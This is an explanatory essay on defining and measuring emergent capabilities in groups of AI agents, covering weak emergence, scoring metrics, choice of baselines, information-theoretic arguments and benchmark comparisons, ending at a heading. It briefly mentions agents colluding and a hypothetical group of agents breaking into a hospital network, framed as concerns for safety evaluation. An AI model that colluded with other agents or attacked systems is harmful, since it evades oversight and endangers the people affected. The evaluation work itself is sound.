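# Operational definitions of emergent capabilities in multi-agent AI systems

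## What does it mean for a group of AI agents to have an emergent capability?

An emergent capability of a group of AI agents is something the group can do that its members cannot, under a stated comparison. An agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, with tools, memory and instructions that let it act over several steps. Two or more agents whose actions or messages affect one another form a multi-agent system, or group. A capability is what a system can do at a stated success rate under stated conditions, which differs from what it tends to do. For example, a model may be able to write malware and still refuse nearly every time. Emergent capabilities matter to engineers deciding whether a group is worth its cost, and to safety researchers and regulators because testing each agent separately could miss what the agents can do together.

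Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Distributional AGI Safety*, in which a group of agents produces a financial analysis report. Agent A, an orchestrator (an agent that assigns work to others), sends agent B to search for market news and corporate filings. Agent C, which specialises in parsing documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can execute code, runs a trend analysis using the figures and the market context. Agent A then writes up the results. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that the group has a capability "that no individual constituent agent holds". They offer the example as an illustration, without trial runs or success rates, leading up to their hypothesis that general intelligence might first appear across a network of narrower agents.

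The claim is plausible, but it depends heavily on how the four agents were equipped. B can search but cannot run code, and D has the reverse limitation. A single agent with a search tool, a document parser and a code interpreter is not hard to build, and it may well produce the report unaided. So the claim holds for these four agents with these tools, but it leaves open whether the group can do anything that a better-equipped single agent could not. Most disputes about emergence in groups of agents depend on an unstated comparison of this kind.

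### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers have argued about emergence since the nineteenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes the general idea as a combination of dependence and autonomy. For example, a tornado depends at every moment on the air and dust that compose it, yet people can understand tornadoes rather well without knowing any particle physics.

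On the simplest definition, a property of a whole is emergent if none of its parts has it. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, rejects this as far too broad, because file cabinets and decks of cards would have emergent properties. So would an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Engineers can build one from simpler gates that don't do this. Mark Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, calls this broad notion "nominal emergence" and then narrows it. For example, being a circle is a nominally emergent property of a set of points, because a single point has no shape. But anyone who knows that the points all lie at the same distance from a centre can immediately deduce that they form a circle. Philosophers call such easily derived properties "resultant".

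Bedau (1997) had already proposed the narrower notion in *Weak Emergence*. It applies to a system made of small parts, with a rule that fixes how each part's state changes from one moment to the next. A large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the external conditions, "but only by simulation", that is, by working through the changes step by step.

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell survives only if two or three were. Nobody knows a formula that predicts whether the R pentomino, a certain pattern of five living cells, will grow forever. One has to run the game to find out that the pattern settles after 1,103 steps into a stable state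 that fits in a region of 51 by 109 cells. In a variant that Bedau calls Spreading Life, any dead cell with a living neighbour comes alive and stays alive. Its future is obvious without running it, so nothing in it is weakly emergent.

Bedau means this as a fact about which derivations exist, regardless of which ones anyone has found. Even an infinitely fast calculator would have to go through the steps. The notion is hard to apply because a proof that no shortcut exists is rarely available, and Bedau admits that he knows of none for the R pentomino. He replies that such claims can still have strong empirical support, though finding a single shortcut would refute one. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, thinks the condition is too lax and adds that the large-scale states must themselves be compressible, meaning that a description much shorter than a full listing captures them.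 Without some such addition, any arbitrary jumble that needs simulating would count.

For Chalmers, a phenomenon is strongly emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case. Bedau writes that "strong emergence starts where scientific explanation ends", and *What is emergence, after all?* (2025) also places it outside scientific method. However, *Emergence* (2025), a review covering fields from physics to computer science, cites the physicists Ellis and Drossel, who argue that condensed matter already provides examples of strong emergence.

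For groups of AI agents there is little need to settle that argument, because weak emergence is the only kind for which a test makes sense. Failure to derive a group's behaviour from its parts cannot show that a derivation is impossible in principle, since the failure could always reflect ignorance. Positive evidence would be some new force or law that operates only in the whole. In software, this would mean processors computing something other than what their instructions dictate because many agents were running, and nobody proposes that. Anyone with the models, the inputs and the random numbers could rerun the group and get the same result.

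Yet weak emergence is not quite what people mean when they credit a group with a new capability. In the financial report example, anyone who knows the agents' tools and the order in which they pass on their work can see that the group should produce a report. That function is resultant, like the circle. The success rate is harder to predict, and in practice someone has to run the group to find out how often the report is correct.

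### Three uses of the word

The best-known use of "emergent" in AI research describes individual models rather than groups. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Performance stays near random over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs steeply. On a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training reached about 2·10²² operations, at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 68 billion parameters.

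Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came mostly from the scoring. Suppose an answer has *L* digits and a model gets each digit right with probability *p*. If only a perfect answer earns credit, and errors are roughly independent, the expected score is about *p*^*L*. For a five-digit answer, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95 moves the score from 3% to 33% to 77%, so steady progress on single digits looks like a sudden leap. When they rescored the same GPT-3 outputs by the number of wrong digits, the leap disappeared, and with more test questions even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics.

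This was less of a refutation than some readers thought. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring might hide gradual gains, though they doubted that this explained everything. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objected to the smooth metrics because, on multiple-choice questions, a model can improve its score under them without getting better at telling right options from wrong ones. A survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a model that can almost do a task is often not much more useful than one that cannot do it at all, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters in practice.

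The same lesson applies to groups. Suppose a job has ten steps and every step must succeed. A single agent that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes about 11% of jobs. If a second agent catches errors and raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the pair finishes about 60%. With a pass mark of 50%, the pair has the capability and the single agent lacks it. This is true and useful, but it describes a moderate gain in reliability, and a reader who saw only the verdict might imagine some new power. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that an emergence claim is stronger when it also holds under a different metric. For a group, that means publishing the success rate for each step along with the share of jobs finished.

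A second use of "emergent" covers group behaviour that nobody planned. Tomašev and colleagues warn of harmful collective behaviour, such as collusion, that may not be predictable from the known properties of each agent. Berti and colleagues list milder examples, including conventions that arise spontaneously in a population of agents. This use describes what a group tends to do. If a hundred agents drift towards the same name for an object, their convention is emergent in this sense. But it adds nothing to what the group can do, since each agent could have produced that name from the start.

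The financial report illustrates the third use, group capability. This use compares a group with its members, whereas Wei and colleagues compared large models with small ones. The capability doesn't have to be surprising. The designer of the four-agent system intended it to produce financial reports, divided the work among the agents and presumably checked that the system worked. Agent B still cannot run code, and no agent can produce the report alone.

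Whether somebody planned the group's ability to write financial reports makes little difference for testing, because an evaluator who examines B, C and D one at a time will miss it either way. There is some reason not to call a planned ability "emergent", though. Chalmers considered a definition on which emergence requires simple parts combined in simple ways, which excludes ordinary computer programs because a programmer put the complexity there. The definition would probably exclude a hand-built pipeline of agents for the same reason.

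### What an operational definition must fix

An operational definition of a term specifies the measurement that decides whether the term applies. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue that most claims of emergence in AI lack such a definition, so researchers cannot compare or properly dispute them. They propose a remedy based on information theory, but their criticism does not depend on it. An operational definition of a group capability has to specify at least five things. The invented values below show what a complete claim about the financial report might look like.

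| Matter to fix | A possible choice | A choice that could reverse the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | Agents A, B, C and D, each with its own tools | Count each tool as a separate part |
| Task | A report on one listed company, from public filings | A summary of a filing supplied in advance |
| Success threshold | All key figures correct in 80% of runs | Most key figures correct in 80% of runs |
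| Comparison | Each of the four agents working alone | One agent with all the tools |
| Conditions | Two hours, live web access, no human help | A whole day, or a person who corrects errors |

Let *s*(X) be the success rate of system X on the task under the stated conditions, and let *t* be the threshold. The group G has the emergent capability, relative to its members, if *s*(G) ≥ *t* while *s*(A), *s*(B), *s*(C) and *s*(D) are all below *t*. If the group is compared with other systems instead, their success rates replace those of the members.

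No theory dictates these choices. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that in their method the analyst decides what counts as a part, what the target is and over what timescale to measure, and that these decisions limit every conclusion. Bedau likewise treats weak emergence as relative to a choice of levels. The verdict need not be arbitrary if the analyst makes these choices before seeing the results, but two teams that choose differently can reach opposite verdicts on the same group without either making a mistake.

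It is also harder to show that a member cannot write the report than to show that the group can. The group only has to produce enough reports, but a member's failures are weaker evidence because, as CSET points out, evaluations can generally reveal the presence of a capability but not its absence. The member might have succeeded with a better prompt; asking a model to think step by step has produced large gains in mathematics. Small samples add to the problem. An agent that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has a 60% chance of failing fifty times in a row, and fifty straight failures rule out only success rates above about 6%, at 95% confidence. "Absent" should therefore mean "below a stated success rate, after a stated effort to draw the capability out".

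Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell hold that researchers should identify an internal mechanism, simpler than the full system, that explains the behaviour, as well as showing a jump on a benchmark. Berti and colleagues favour this stricter standard. The standard was intended for single models and is hard to meet, and most of the 137 emergent abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued remain untested against it. Groups of agents are in one respect easier to study, because experimenters can read and block the agents' messages. If the report is just as good when C's figures never reach D, then cooperation between those two agents was not the source of the capability.

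### Entropy and mutual information

Success rates show whether a group outperforms its members. They do not show how far the agents' outputs depend on one another, and for that researchers turn to information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a variable is the average amount of uncertainty about its value. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question with evenly matched odds. A coin with two heads has none, because there is nothing to find out. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time falls in between, at about 0.47 bits: one can usually guess the result, though not always. The general formula is

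*H*(X) = −Σ *p*(x) log₂ *p*(x),

where the sum runs over all possible values x and *p*(x) is the probability of each.

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable saves in describing another. Suppose one agent flips a fair coin and sends the result to a second agent over a poor connection, so that the second agent records it correctly 90% of the time. Before looking at the second agent's record, an observer faces one bit of uncertainty about the coin. Afterwards 0.47 bits remain, so the record carries about 0.53 bits of information about the flip. With a perfect connection the figure would be a full bit. If the second agent ignored the message and flipped a coin of its own, the figure would be zero. In symbols,

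*I*(X;Y) = *H*(X) − *H*(X|Y),

where *H*(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. The quantity is the same in both directions: the flip carries as much information about the record as the record does about the flip.

In the financial report example, the measure could indicate whether A uses C's work. An experimenter could run the group on many companies and compute the mutual information between the revenue figures that C extracts and those in A's final text. A value near zero would suggest that A ignores C. A high value is harder to interpret, because A might have taken the same numbers directly from the filing rather than from C. To rule that out, the experimenter can replace C's figures with random ones and check whether those appear in the report.

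## How much better than its members must a group be?

A group's success rate is little evidence of emergence without a baseline to compare it with. An evaluator might use the success rate of the average member, the best member, or all the members working separately with their answers pooled. The baseline might also be a single agent with the same total computation as the group, and perhaps the same information and tools. The group gain is the amount by which the group's success rate exceeds the baseline. The same group can have a large gain over one baseline and perform worse than another.

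| Baseline | Explanation that a gain over it rules out |
|---|---|
| Average member | A member picked at random would do as well |
| Best member | The strongest member would do as well alone |
| Unconnected members, answers pooled | More attempts would do as well without any messages |
| One agent with the same total computation | More computation would do as well without a group |
| One agent with the same computation and all the group's information and tools | Better access would do as well without a group |

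The second and third baselines in the table are each at least as hard to beat as the one above it, provided that the pool always picks a correct answer when it contains one. The last two are usually harder still, but four different models working separately might beat any one of them, however much computation that one gets.

### The average member and the best member

Psychologists worked out most of these comparisons in experiments on people. Hill (1982), in *Group Versus Individual Performance*, distinguished between comparing a group with an individual, with the most competent individual, with the pooled answers of people who work apart, and with mathematical models of performance. Later researchers called a gain over the average member "weak synergy" and a gain over the best member "strong synergy". Information theorists use "synergy" for something else, so naming the baseline is clearer.

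*When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together* (Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues, 2014) measured both gains with a survival exercise. In it, 146 Romanian students imagined that their plane had crashed in the frozen north of Canada and ranked 12 items by importance, first alone and then in groups of about three. Rankings closer to an expert's earned higher scores. The 48 groups scored a mean of 0.2 points below their average member and 5.5 points below their best member, with the best members scoring about 21.5.

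Beating the members' average is a weak requirement, because a group can meet it and still do worse than its best member. If four agents solve 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of tasks, a group of them that solves 60% is 20 points above their average but 10 points below the fourth agent. The group has no emergent capability relative to its members, because the fourth agent reaches every success threshold that the group reaches.

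"Best member" can mean the member with the highest overall score or whichever member was right on each question. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams of four language models that discussed questions and then voted could match or exceed their best member. On 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the team scored 28% and the best single model 29%, a relative shortfall of about 3%. The paper reports a shortfall of 41%, because it compares the team with whichever member was right on each question, and that standard gives 47.5%. When told which member had the most expertise on each question, the team scored 36%, above the best single model but still far below 47.5%. No single member scores 47.5%, so this standard is really a pooled baseline.

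### Process loss

Hackman (1998), in *Why Teams Don’t Work*, recalls a class in which the psychologist Ivan Steiner wrote an equation on the board:

actual productivity = potential productivity − process losses.

Potential productivity is what a group could achieve in theory with its members' resources. Process losses come from problems such as poor coordination and weak motivation. Hackman was surprised that Steiner's equation had no term for process gains and thought it needed one, but he later concluded that the evidence did not justify adding it. Interacting groups usually do worse than "nominal" groups, in which the experimenter combines the contributions of people who never meet. Hill's review supported Steiner's theory but also found some evidence of process gain.

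Part of this disagreement is about definitions. If potential productivity means the most that the members could achieve with perfect cooperation, no group can exceed it, so a term for gains makes no sense. A process gain is possible only against a lower baseline, such as the pooled work of people who never met. Process loss is then a negative group gain, and its size also depends on the baseline.

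A simple model shows how discussion can raise or lower a group's accuracy. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), which proposes a method for evaluating groups of language models, assumes that in each round a fixed share *a* of the wrong agents switch to the right answer and a fixed share *b* of the right agents switch to a wrong one. Accuracy then moves towards *a*/(*a* + *b*), where corrections and new errors cancel out. If *a* is 20% and *b* is 10%, accuracy moves towards 67%. A group that starts with 40% of its agents right has 48% right after one round, while a group that starts with 80% right falls to 76%. Discussion therefore helps groups that start below 67% and harms those that start above it. The model is crude, since real agents are presumably more likely to change their minds when more of the others disagree with them.

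Differences between members may matter as well. Larson (2007), in *Deep diversity and strong synergy*, simulated problem solvers searching for the best of too many options to check one by one. Groups whose members used different search strategies outperformed even their best members. Cooperation during the search helped these groups but hurt groups whose members all searched the same way. Although the solvers were simulated, the result gives some reason to expect less from a group made of copies of one AI model.

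### Pooling the answers of unconnected agents

A group can beat each of its members without any help from discussion. Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, showed that members' abilities alone could explain the results of an experiment by Shaw, which social scientists had cited for some twenty years as evidence that groups solve problems better than individuals. Shaw had credited the interaction within the groups. Hoppe, in *Individual and Group Memorization and Problem-Solving*, explains that in Lorge and Solomon's model a group is more likely to solve a problem simply because it contains more people.

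If each of *N* members solves a task with probability *p*, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of them solves it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If four agents each solve 40% of tasks and fail independently, all four fail on 0.6⁴ = 13% of tasks, and at least one succeeds on the other 87%. If the same agents solve 70% when they exchange messages, the connected group is 30 points better than its best member but 17 points worse than the agents working apart. With a threshold of 60%, the connected group has an emergent capability relative to its members. But the unconnected pool has it too, and the messages may have done more harm than good.

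The figure of 87% is correct if the agents fail independently. But copies of one model often fail on the same tasks, and if their failures overlapped completely, the pool would solve 40%, the same as a single agent. If each agent tended to succeed where the others failed, the pool would solve more than 87%. An evaluator should therefore run the members separately on the same tasks and count the tasks that at least one of them solves, rather than rely on the formula.

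It also assumes perfect selection, meaning the pool submits the right answer whenever any agent finds it. Voting does much worse. With ties broken at random, a vote among the four picks the right answer on only 35% of tasks if wrong agents always give the same wrong answer, which is below the rate for one agent. If no two wrong agents ever agree, the vote is right on 61% of tasks. A connected group at 70% therefore beats the vote in both cases but scores below perfect selection.

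Perfect selection is more realistic for some tasks than for others. In *The more the merrier?*, Amir, Amir and colleagues (2018) gave some participants a route puzzle, which required finding a closed path that visits every point once, and gave others a strategy game in which players take turns moving through a network until one of them is stuck. The hard versions were about equally difficult, and fewer than one in five people solved either. Participants then judged solutions the experimenters showed them. Among people who had failed the route puzzle, 88% accepted a correct solution, compared with 36% among those who had failed the game.

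Amir and colleagues used these rates to simulate groups that decide by majority. On the route puzzle, performance kept improving as groups grew. On the game, it peaked at 12 members and then declined, although larger groups were more likely to contain someone with the right answer. Perfect selection is thus a fair assumption when answers are easy to check, as with a program that must pass a set of tests. It is too optimistic for tasks such as a business forecast, where nobody can check the answer until later.

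### Repeated attempts and equal computation

Pooling doesn't require several agents. Psychonomic Society's *When two talking heads are better than two flips of a coin* notes that the average of several estimates by one person can beat any single one of them. AI agents can repeat a task far more easily than people can, which affects what it means to say that no member can do it. If an agent has a 5% chance of success per attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once passes 50% at the fourteenth attempt and reaches 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92% after 50. A claim that a member lacks a capability therefore has to include the number of attempts and whether the agent or its user can recognise a success.

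The calculation can also overstate the benefit of repeated tries. A 5% success rate across many tasks might mean that the agent always solves one task in twenty and never solves the rest, in which case 50 tries are no better than one. Failed tries may also prevent further ones, just as a bank card usually stops working after a few wrong PINs.

A group of *K* AI agents that runs for *T* rounds makes about *K* × *T* calls to a model, where a single agent might make one. To find out whether coordination helps, an evaluator can compare the group with a compute-matched baseline, in which one agent or several unconnected agents get the same total computation as the group.

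Counting calls is not enough, because agents also spend computation reading one another's messages. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that each call has a 500-token prompt and produces a 500-token answer. Four agents that debate for three rounds make 12 calls, which use 12,000 tokens. In the second and third rounds, each agent also reads the three messages that the others have just written, and this adds another 12,000. The debate costs as much as 24 separate answers. In general the number is

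*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*,

where *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in one call, here one half. Comparing this debate with four separate answers, one for each agent, would give the baseline only a sixth of the group's computation.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources that a comparison might match: tokens spent on reasoning, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent samples, and the use of external tools. A comparison can rarely equalise them all. For example, agents working in parallel may finish sooner than one agent but cost more. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi asks evaluators to choose which resources to match before they see the results, and then applies an asymmetric rule. A group's gain counts only over a baseline that used at least as much of the matched resources as the group did. A baseline that does as well as the group while using no more rules out a gain.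 If the group beats a baseline that used less, the result is undetermined, since the baseline might have caught up with more resources.

A gain credited to the group is measured against one particular baseline, and the best possible single-agent method for the task may be one that nobody has tried.

### One agent with everything the group has

Even with equal computation, a group may outperform a single agent because its members have information or tools that the single agent lacks. In the financial report example, a single agent with an enormous computing budget but no search tool would fail simply because it couldn't search. The strictest baseline therefore also gives the single agent all the group's information and tools.

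Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, apply this idea to information. They divide each task between two copies of a model so that neither half is enough to determine the answer. The copies then exchange messages until one submits a solution. The "collaboration tax" is the score of one copy that sees the whole task minus the score of the pair. Suppose a copy with half the task scores 10%, the pair scores 60%, and one copy with the whole task scores 95%. The pair then scores 50 points higher than a copy with half the task, and the collaboration tax is 35 points.

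Sun and colleagues deliberately use tasks that one fully informed agent should find easy. The tax therefore measures coordination well but is a poor test for new capabilities, because a group can barely beat an agent that scores close to 100%. They trace the idea to Jacob Marschak's work on the economics of teams in the 1950s. An ideal decision-maker with everyone's information can always do at least as well as a team whose members each have part of it.

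### The data processing argument

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) makes a similar argument for language models. It relies on the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot add information about whatever the data describe.

1. Let Y be the correct answer and C the full context, meaning everything that a single agent can read, including its own earlier reasoning.
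2. The agents in a group answer on the basis of messages, M, which they compute from C, possibly with some randomness. To someone who already has C, the messages reveal nothing more about Y.
3. By the inequality, *I*(Y;C) ≥ *I*(Y;M). The context carries at least as many bits of information about the answer as the messages do.
4. Take any rule for choosing an answer from M. A single agent that holds C can generate the same messages that the group would have generated and then apply the same rule. It will be right just as often.
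5. Therefore the lowest error rate that anyone could achieve with C is no higher than the lowest error rate achievable with M.

If C is the coin flip from the earlier example and M is the second agent's 90%-accurate record of it, someone who knows C can always be right, while someone who knows only M will be wrong at least 10% of the time.

Tran and Kiela present this as an argument about agents with equal budgets of reasoning tokens, and in their experiments single agents mostly did match or beat groups with the same budget. The proof, however, includes no budget and compares the best conceivable use of C with the best conceivable use of M, regardless of how much computation either would take. Step 4 connects the proof loosely to computation, because one agent could play all the group's roles in turn with roughly the same amount of it, though this would take longer than a group working in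 parallel. But a real model that answers in one pass does not play those roles in turn.

### Where the argument stops applying

The proof is valid, but it applies to a particular group only if one agent can hold the whole context, uses it perfectly, and misses none of the new observations the group makes. These conditions often fail in practice.

Sometimes no single agent can hold C. The material may be longer than a model can read at once, and *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) mentions dividing such material among agents as one way groups can improve accuracy. Or the law may forbid two hospitals from merging their patient records but let their agents exchange summaries. Then the proof compares the group with an agent that nobody can build. Each real member can still learn something new from messages, as long as the other members' private material bears on the answer. If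 that private material adds nothing to what all the agents already share, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that messages cannot add information either.

A file's length is a weaker reason than a legal restriction for not testing a single agent, because one agent can read a long file in pieces and keep notes. An evaluator should try this before crediting the group.

Models also use what they read imperfectly. Tran and Kiela represent this by replacing C with a degraded version. The inequality still guarantees that the original context carries at least as much information as the messages, but the degraded version may carry less. They tested this by replacing some of the text's tokens with random ones. A single agent beat a chain of agents that worked through the question in steps when 30% of the tokens were replaced, but the chain did better at 70%. Both systems worked from corrupted text, so the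 chain probably did better because it handled that text better, not because it had more information.

Limited computation can have the same effect on clean text. The product of two large prime numbers determines both of them, so it carries all the information about its factors, but finding them may still take an enormous amount of work. A message that states the factors adds no bits of information but saves the reader that work. Agents can help one another in the same way, by passing on the results of computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore holds that information theory alone cannot rank debate against repeated sampling given equal resources, because a limited model can improve by computing more on the same context, and communication is one way to do so.

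Perfect use also covers background knowledge, because the ideal agent in the proof may apply any rule, including one that reproduces everything a specialised medical model learned in training. A real general-purpose model may lack that knowledge, so a group of different models can outperform each of its members even when they all read the same text. The group may also benefit because different models tend to make different mistakes.

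New observations also undermine the argument. An agent that searches the web or runs a program obtains information that was not in C, so its messages no longer depend on C alone. Tran and Kiela leave tools out of their study. An evaluator can repair the comparison by giving the single agent the same tools, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends. The single agent can then usually make the same observations, but it may not be able to make them in time or from two places at once. It may also lack the necessary authorization. For example, if a bank requires two account holders to approve each large payment, two agents with an account each can make the payment, but a single agent with one account cannot, however capable it is.

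### Choosing a baseline

An engineer deciding whether to pay for a group wants to know whether something cheaper would work. The natural baseline is the best single agent that the same budget can buy, with every tool and document the engineer could realistically give it. Time matters as well as cost, because a group that costs five times as much may still be worth having if it finishes overnight instead of in a week. A comparison with the average member is irrelevant to this decision, and so is a comparison with a fully informed agent if the information has to stay separate, as with the two hospitals.

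To show that interaction produces something new, a group must outperform its own members working separately, with the same total computation and the same method of choosing the final answer. Otherwise, repeated attempts could explain the result. Comparing the group with a single agent that has all the information helps identify the source of any gain. If that agent does as well as the group, the gain may have come from pooling information that was divided among the members. Pooling can be valuable, but it isn't evidence that groups reason in ways that single agents cannot.

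A strict baseline can be falsely reassuring when the concern is danger. Suppose that four connected agents can break into a hospital's network in 70% of attempts, and that the same four working separately would get in 87% of the time. The group fails the scientist's test, but that doesn't make the hospital any safer. The success rate itself matters most, measured with the budget and number of attempts available to an attacker.

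To judge whether existing tests would have caught a danger, safety evaluators should compare the group with its members as they were actually tested, which may mean one agent at a time with a few tries each. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time can look harmless in such a test, but if 50 unconnected copies make independent attempts, there is a 92% chance that at least one succeeds. The copies never exchange messages, so a test for the effects of interaction alone would also miss the danger. Evaluators should therefore test pools of unconnected copies as well as connected groups.

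## Do today's groups of AI agents pass these tests?

Groups of AI agents often outperform a single agent that tries a task once. They much less often beat a baseline that uses the same amount of computation, and when they do, it is mostly on work that splits into separate parts.

Published scores often leave the baseline unclear. R&D World (2026) lists figures from the AI company Anthropic for BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Its model Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a group, so the group made a little over half as many errors. The list does not include how much computation each score took, so the group may have scored higher simply by searching more.

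Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies to see how much the choice of baseline mattered. In 123 comparisons, a group had beaten a single answer from one model. In 53 of these, the group no longer won when the baseline was several separate answers combined without any communication. Across 474 comparisons with pooled or resource-matched baselines, groups scored 4.2 points lower on average and did better in only about a quarter. Six of the nine studies had set out to check earlier claims, so the collection leans towards sceptical results.

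### Reasoning over the same text

Tran and Kiela tested questions that require chaining several facts together, from two datasets called FRAMES and MuSiQue. They used four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. One agent competed with five group designs:

- a chain of agents, each taking the next step of a plan
- agents working on separate subtasks in parallel
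- agents with different roles, such as fact extractor and sceptic
- a debate between two agents
- several independent agents, with a judge to pick the best answer

Every system had the same cap on thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on reasoning, excluding prompts and final answers. With a cap of 1,000, the single agent averaged 41.8% across models and datasets, and debate, the best group design, averaged 38.8%. With a cap of 10,000, the single agent and the best group effectively tied, at 42.6% and 42.3%. Groups clearly led only at 100 tokens (37.0% to 29.0%), where the models barely reason. The cap excludes the agents' messages, so a group could do some of its reasoning in them, which may explain part of its lead.

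Some individual results favoured groups. On MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% and the ordinary single agent scored 41.9%. But instructing the single agent to compare interpretations of the question before answering raised its score to 45.5%, which removed most of the gap.

Each kind of system also answers some questions that the other gets wrong. Tran and Kiela compared the single agent with the chain on 1,175 MuSiQue questions, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both were right on 265, only the single agent on 124, and only the chain on 72. Always picking the correct answer when only one system had it would raise accuracy from the single agent's 33% to 39%. The chain covered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent. This sometimes turned up an answer that the single agent had missed, but it also led the chain away from the question at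 times.

The chain's advantage on heavily corrupted text also appeared when Tran and Kiela masked 70% of the tokens instead of replacing them with random ones, but not when they deleted tokens or added irrelevant sentences on similar topics. Irrelevant sentences are probably the closest of these to what agents encounter in practice, so the result only weakly supports using a chain on long, cluttered documents.

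Agents in a debate can also persuade one another of a wrong answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, debate exam questions for three rounds. They scored 56.7%, while a vote among 16 separate answers scored 58.1% and used about 30% fewer tokens. The difference in accuracy is within the margin of error. However, the debates ended with all five agents agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five answers produced separately.

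### Work that splits into parts

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest comparison. It tested nine models on six benchmarks with tools, for 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design. All systems had the same prompts, tools and budget of reasoning tokens, which averaged about 4,800 per attempt. The table shows average success rates for a single agent and two of the four group designs. In the independent design, agents work apart and a further step combines their outputs. In the centralised design, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results.

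| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent agents | Centralised group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (company analysis) | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% |

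Finance Agent closely resembles the four-agent financial report, except that here the single agent has all the tools. With a success threshold of 50%, the centralised group and the independent agents both have the capability on average, and the single agent lacks it. The centralised group scored 28 points higher than the single agent. About 20 of those points came without any messages between the workers, and coordination added the other 8. Coordination's share might be even smaller if the independent agents' outputs had been compared or put to a vote instead of just joined together.

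Kim and colleagues attribute the gain to the structure of the work. One agent can research regulatory news while another reads filings and a third looks at operations, whereas a single agent follows these leads one at a time and often not in much depth. In PlanCraft, by contrast, each action changes what the next one should be. A single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. The centralised group assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although the lookup took no time and every agent could already see the inventory.

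The groups and single agents were only partly matched on computation. Centralised groups took about 28 turns per task, compared with about 7 for single agents. Single agents also achieved roughly three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens at almost the same overall success rate, which implies that the groups used far more tokens in total. This extra computation makes the groups' losses more convincing and their gains on Finance Agent less so.

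*When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines separable work more precisely. It represents a task as a graph in which each point is a step, and a line joins two steps if the later one goes noticeably worse without the earlier one. A line is a bridge if removing it splits the graph in two. A bridge is a good place to hand work to another agent, because only one earlier result has to be passed on. In a task with few bridges, almost any division cuts several lines, and the agents must share information for each line cut.

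Yuan and colleagues' results with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna fit this account. On Terminal Bench 2.1, where steps depend heavily on one another, the single agent solved 77% of tasks and three existing group methods solved 69% to 73%. On AgentIF-OneDay, a set of everyday assistant tasks, the single agent scored 62 and the same three methods scored 63 to 67. They also built their own method, which delegates only at predicted bridges. It scored 74 on the everyday tasks and used about as many tokens as the single agent, so extra computation probably doesn't explain the gain. They did not compare it with a pool of separate attempts.

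Software development often has the structure that suits groups least. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the best coding agents in one set of experiments lost nearly half their capability when two had to share the work.

### Context limits and the cost of messages

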